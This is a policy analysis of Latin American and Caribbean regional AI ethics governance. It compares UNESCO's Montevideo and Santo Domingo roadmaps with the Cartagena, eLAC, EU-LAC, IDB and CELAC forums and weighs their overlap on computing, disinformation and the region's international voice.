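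In a statement of 2 July, UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) credited the countries with agreeing on "concrete priorities" and strengthening the machinery of regional cooperation. The new Roadmap has the same five lines of action as the old one and the same horizon of twelve months. The ministers presented it as a move from planning to implementation, and some of the outputs in the OECD's summary support that description better than others:

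| Subject | Roadmap 2024-2025 | Roadmap 2026-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Subgroup of national institutions | Regional group of specialists and a rapid-response playbook |
| Gender | Exchange of experience and a practical guide | Open online course on bringing gender into AI policy |
| Data | Recommendations for national policies | Regional data infrastructure standard |
| Computing infrastructure | Study of regional demand | Studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes |

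A standard is more ambitious than a set of recommendations, and a course can reach more people than a guide. However, the countries are following up an infrastructure study with further studies. The OECD lists only some of the outputs, so there may be others on skills, public security or the environment.

The plans for tackling disinformation changed the most. The subgroup planned in 2024 was for national institutions. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* reports that the new group will bring together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. Specialists may work faster than government bodies and be harder for a ruling party to influence during an election. But they will have less authority to act, so the playbook will be useful only if national institutions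 adopt it.

Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told the same outlet that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in generative models' output. This is a good reason not to expect a technical filter from the group, but a weaker objection to a playbook, because officials can trace and correct a specific false claim, such as one about a polling station, without a general test for truth.

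The ministers in Santo Domingo also renewed two decisions from Montevideo, on a permanent Working Group and an annual summit. The wording on the group is slightly stronger, since the group must now monitor the Roadmap as well as provide a forum for dialogue. The governments had just failed to keep their promise of annual summits. To keep it this time, they would have to meet again by about June 2027.

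Federico Lecumberry, who was not at the summit, complained that sovereignty is missing from the new agreement, the Santo Domingo Declaration. By sovereignty he meant the use of knowledge generated by and for the region, and he considered regional agreements fundamental because AI is a geopolitical issue. His complaint is hard to verify because the declaration's full text does not seem to be public. The OECD's summary doesn't contain the word "sovereignty", which is consistent with the complaint but can't prove it.

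If Lecumberry is right, the loss is probably more symbolic than practical. The Montevideo Declaration uses the phrase "digital sovereignty", but the Roadmap 2024-2025 never does. A government that wanted to rely less on foreign suppliers would gain more from a finished computing centre than from that phrase in a preamble. The products on computing and data would do the most for the region's independence, and both subjects remain in the new plan.

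Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America from its Montevideo office, said that UNESCO's most important indicator is how many countries turn the commitments into concrete public policies, not how many documents they produce. This is a better measure, especially for the first Roadmap, which consisted mainly of documents. It is also harder to apply, because many of these governments were already writing AI policies and would have continued without the summits.

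The Dominican Republic, which hosted the summit, offered an early test case. *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (Fernández, 2026) reported on the summit's first day that the government would approve an AI ethics code by decree within days. The code would govern how public bodies develop, buy and use AI systems. Such a decree would count under Burbano's measure, but its timing alone is not enough evidence to attribute it to the regional process. None of the eleven products deals specifically with public purchasing, and a government hosting a summit on AI ethics has its own reasons to announce a code.

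## The Declaration among the region's other AI forums

The Montevideo summit was one of four regional meetings held within three months in 2024 at which governments discussed AI policy. Colombia hosted the first in August, Uruguay the second in October, and Chile the other two in the same week of November. Many of the same countries took part in each, often through the same agency. None of these forums has authority over another, so coordination depends on what they agree to share and on officials who attend more than one.

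### The Cartagena summit

Colombia's ministry of information and communication technologies (MinTIC) convened the Cartagena summit of 8 and 9 August 2024, where seventeen countries adopted a declaration. One aim was to contribute to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted that September. MinTIC's programme, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, allowed fifteen minutes for the adoption, as did the Montevideo programme two months later.

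In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias*, the countries mostly promise to exchange knowledge about computing capacity, experience of AI in public services, and good practice in training and education. They also agree to share good practice on building general-purpose AI models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures. None of the eleven products in the Montevideo roadmap deals directly with such models.

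The Cartagena ministers mentioned the regional roadmap then in preparation and expected the October summit in Montevideo to consolidate the region's efforts. The *Declaration of Montevideo* thanks unnamed "initiatives led by the different countries of the region" but never mentions Cartagena. The OECD's summary, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026), files the Cartagena text under UNESCO as part of the same regional process, but notes that it did not come from a formal UNESCO summit.

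### eLAC

eLAC is much older than the Montevideo process. Governments adopted its first plan in 2005, and their ministers have renewed it at regular conferences since. According to ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean*, a board of seven countries under Chile's chairmanship supervises the work between conferences, and each country names a focal point. ECLAC is the technical secretariat.

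The ministers met in Santiago on 7 and 8 November 2024, five weeks after Montevideo. ECLAC (2024) counted 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries there. They approved a two-year agenda, ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024), with 38 objectives ranging from rural broadband to digital signatures. Every line of action in the Montevideo roadmap has a counterpart among them, including ethical frameworks for AI, skills, gender, environmental uses and processing power. Another objective addresses disinformation. Unlike the roadmap, eLAC2026 sets some numerical targets, such as doubling the share of the population with 5G coverage from 36% in 2023.

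The eLAC ministers also issued a declaration, which is easily confused with the 2023 text because the two share a name. ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024) recognises the region's "joint efforts" on AI governance but names neither the Montevideo summit nor UNESCO. That is odd, since it also thanks Uruguay for chairing eLAC from 2022 to 2024.

The two processes were better connected through their staff. Chile's science ministry and AGESIC worked on both, since they also helped to coordinate eLAC's working group on AI. The group's purpose, according to CEPAL's *Reunión Preparatoria Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), was technical debate about the concepts and methods of AI policy. It planned workshops in coordination with other forums, especially on applying UNESCO's ethical principles. Its mandate ran only until the November conference. ECLAC recorded that the head of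 AGESIC's information society department reported there on the work of eLAC's groups. Virginia Pardo, Uruguay's delegate at Santo Domingo, came from the same department.

A technical group and a political one can divide the work sensibly, especially when the same people run both, but the number of groups has kept growing. In January 2025 eLAC's board set up a working group for the Caribbean, whose first subgroup is on AI, according to eLAC (2025).

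### Red GEALC, Europe and the development bank

The Montevideo ministers named Red GEALC alongside eLAC, although AI is a small part of its work. The network brings together the digital government authorities of the member countries of the Organization of American States (OAS), with Andorra, Spain and Portugal as observers, according to Gob.pe's *Inter-American Network of Digital Government (Red Gealc)*. Its members exchange software, experts and training. At their annual meeting in Guatemala in October 2025, they agreed to promote cross-border public services and to cooperate more on cybersecurity, according to vLex's *Países miembros de red interamericana de gobierno digital impulsan servicios digitales transfronterizos* (2025). The network is probably useful to the Montevideo process mainly in practical ways, because its members run the government systems in which officials would use AI.

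The EU-LAC Digital Alliance is a voluntary partnership between the European Union and countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Twenty of those countries joined when it was founded in 2023, and four more had joined by 2025. Of the fifteen countries that the OECD associates with the Montevideo Declaration, only Cuba and Curaçao are outside the Alliance. Its dialogues on AI produce lists of possible joint activities, and each country says which ones interest it. The Alliance's *Operational takeaways on AI* (2024), from a dialogue in Santiago on 5 and 6 November 2024, describes these activities as non-binding. The activities include help with drafting national AI rules and workshops on the EU's AI Act.

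The organisers of these dialogues made some effort to coordinate with other forums. They held two AI sessions back to back with eLAC meetings, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Takeaways of the EU LAC Digital Policy Dialogues* (EEAS, 2025). Uruguay, Chile and Brazil led both sessions with Spain, Slovenia, ECLAC and the European Commission. IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, has run the Alliance's work on AI since May 2025, according to its own announcement (IRCAI, 2025).

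The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) started its own series a year later, when it convened a policy dialogue with Costa Rica's government in San José on 4 and 5 December 2025. IDB reported delegations from more than twenty countries and described the goal as a regional roadmap for responsible AI in the public sector. Officials worked in groups by subregion, and IDB's *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* shows that one session was only for country delegations. The OECD also collected comments at the meeting on a toolkit for governments writing AI policy.

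The dialogue overlaps with the Montevideo roadmap's workshops for decision makers and aimed to produce another roadmap. The bank's announcement does not mention the existing one. This may be partly because the first Montevideo roadmap had reached its deadline in October and the organisers had postponed the summit meant to replace it.

The presidents and prime ministers of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) also address AI briefly in paragraph 23 of their *Declaración de Bogotá* (2026), dated 21 March. The paragraph calls for a multilateral framework that promotes compatible, responsible, ethical and safe approaches to AI and other emerging technologies, and for more dialogue within CELAC on infrastructure, skills and data. It creates no programme and does not refer to the Montevideo process. Argentina dissociated itself from the preceding paragraph, on climate finance,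 but not from this one, so its absence from the OECD's Montevideo list probably doesn't reflect a general refusal to join regional texts on ethical AI.

### Computing as an example of overlap

Nearly all of these forums cover computing infrastructure. The Montevideo roadmap and the EU-LAC dialogue a month later are the easiest to compare, because both divide the topic into specific activities.

| | Montevideo roadmap, October 2024 | EU-LAC dialogue, November 2024 |
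|---|---|---|
| Aim | Estimate of the region's current and potential demand | Network for AI and supercomputing across both regions |
| Activities | One study, covering existing initiatives, shared use and ways to pay | Policy dialogues, a yearly school, researcher exchanges, joint projects, workshops and study visits |
| Participants | The region as a whole | Countries that register interest in each activity |
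| Money | Help from UNESCO and CAF, with no amount | Initial budget of €3 million, reported in July 2025 |
| New computers | None | None |

Both plans concern computing, but they overlap only partly. The study planned in the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean* would estimate how much computing governments need, while the EU mainly offers training and contact with people who already run large shared machines. One of the EU's models is LUMI, a supercomputing consortium that includes ten European countries. The plans overlap on shared use, since both would have officials work out how several countries could build or use centres jointly. A government planning such a centre would want both the demand figures and the European experience.

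The forums also attract different countries. Six countries in the region registered interest in all five of the EU-LAC computing activities: Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. Of these, only the Dominican Republic and Jamaica are on the OECD's Montevideo list. Uruguay, which was leading the Working Group, registered interest in two activities. Chile's government registered interest in none, although CAF had already picked Chile as one of the first sites to study for a computing centre.

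The connection between the two is weak. The EU-LAC text recommends coordinating with UNESCO and CAF on AI governance, but its computing section does not repeat this and instead refers to SCALAC, a network of the region's academic computing centres. The text does not mention the demand study that ministers had approved a month before. CAF could apparently have passed the study's results to the EU's network, and may have done so privately.

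Money is the larger problem. The €3 million budget in EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025) can pay for training and for linking existing machines, but not for a leading supercomputer. The countries at Cartagena promised exchanges on computing capacity, and the eLAC ministers made investment in processing power an objective without giving an amount. Governments in the region endorsed four texts on computing in three months, none of which specifies who would pay for a large machine. CAF may eventually help with the funding. UWI reported that Enrique Zapata, who coordinates the bank's work on AI, told a Caribbean conference that it was working with countries to finance such infrastructure.

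### Is it a problem to have so many forums?

The main argument against having several forums is that they take up officials' time. A small agency may have only a few officials who understand AI policy well enough to negotiate on it. AGESIC led the Working Group, had helped to coordinate eLAC's AI group and hosted visiting delegations while also running Uruguay's digital government. For the San José dialogue, Presidencia de Uruguay (2025) authorised AGESIC's executive director and a board member to be away for five days. The organisers paid for flights, hotels and meals, and Uruguay paid 49 dollars for insurance. A government therefore pays almost nothing directly to attend another forum, which makes invitations easy to accept, but its senior officials still spend a week away from their other work.

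The close timing of the meetings adds to the strain. IRCAI lists a high-level EU-LAC dialogue on AI in Antigua Guatemala on 24 September 2025, eight days before the Santo Domingo summit was due to open. Red GEALC met in the same city a month later. The crowded schedule could have contributed to the summit's postponement, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Supporters of having several forums can point to what each contributes. UNESCO has the ethical standard, ECLAC has statistics and two decades of practice, the EU has experience with binding rules and shared supercomputers, and the IDB says it has supported more than 100 AI projects. Some countries also have access to one forum but not another. Belize signed neither the 2023 Santiago Declaration nor the Cartagena text, and it is not on the OECD's Montevideo list, but it belongs to the Digital Alliance and took part in San José.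 *Advancing Belize's Digital Future through Responsible AI* (2025), from Belize's Ministry of E-governance, describes such regional engagements as "critical" for a small developing state.

Cuba's position would make a merger difficult. It adopted the Cartagena Declaration with a reservation about the paragraph thanking the OAS, the IDB, the EU and other international organisations, on the grounds that some of them do not represent every country in the region. Merging the forums might therefore mean losing either Cuba or some of the current funding.

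Several forums are therefore probably worth keeping, but this doesn't justify separate, uncoordinated roadmaps. Governments in the region seem to agree. At the EU-LAC dialogue in São Paulo in July 2025, which 21 of them attended, they called for stronger integration of the Digital Alliance, eLAC2026 and what EEAS called "UNESCO-CAF's Montevideo Declaration". That label is a little unfair to the ministers who approved the Declaration, but it suggests that Europeans saw the process as belonging to its two sponsors. The governments could do much of the integration themselves, since they sit on eLAC's board and lead the Working Group. A shared calendar and one public list of studies under way would be an easy first step.

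### The region's voice abroad

At Santiago the ministers had seen a benefit in coordinated regional positions on AI. The Montevideo roadmap refers to "moving forward towards regional positions" on AI ethics, but none of its products is a regional position. In the Cartagena text, which is firmer, the countries agreed to use their regional meetings to settle coordinated positions for international forums and to defend the region's interests there.

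The best-documented regional contribution to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, came from civil society and universities. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the ethics organisation prepared its position paper with help from UNESCO and the Dominican agency OGTIC. More than 20 organisations joined an online meeting on 19 June, and participants then met in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before the ministers' summit opened. Eighteen organisations, including Chile's national AI centre, endorsed the final text.

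The paper's English version, Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), cites the Santiago and Montevideo declarations in its preamble, alongside UNESCO's Recommendation and the Council of Europe's AI convention. It later lists both declarations and the Santo Domingo Declaration among the region's strengths. The three texts thus serve as evidence that the region already has its own agenda, which is useful to a group asking for a hearing in Geneva.

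The detailed recommendations, however, rely on UNESCO's standard and its RAM, human rights law and the Council of Europe's convention, not on any of the three declarations. For regional institutions, they refer to eLAC. Many of the demands, including binding rules and outright bans, go well beyond anything the ministers approved.

There seems to be no record of a government delegation arguing from the Montevideo text in Geneva, or of UN language that followed it, either of which would be stronger evidence of influence. The summit process did give the organisations a place to meet, with help from UNESCO and the host government. Governments that want to speak together may find CELAC more suitable, since its Bogotá declaration already calls on the country holding its presidency to seek opportunities for joint statements in multilateral forums when members agree. Uruguay, which led the Working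 Group until June 2026, also took on the CELAC presidency.
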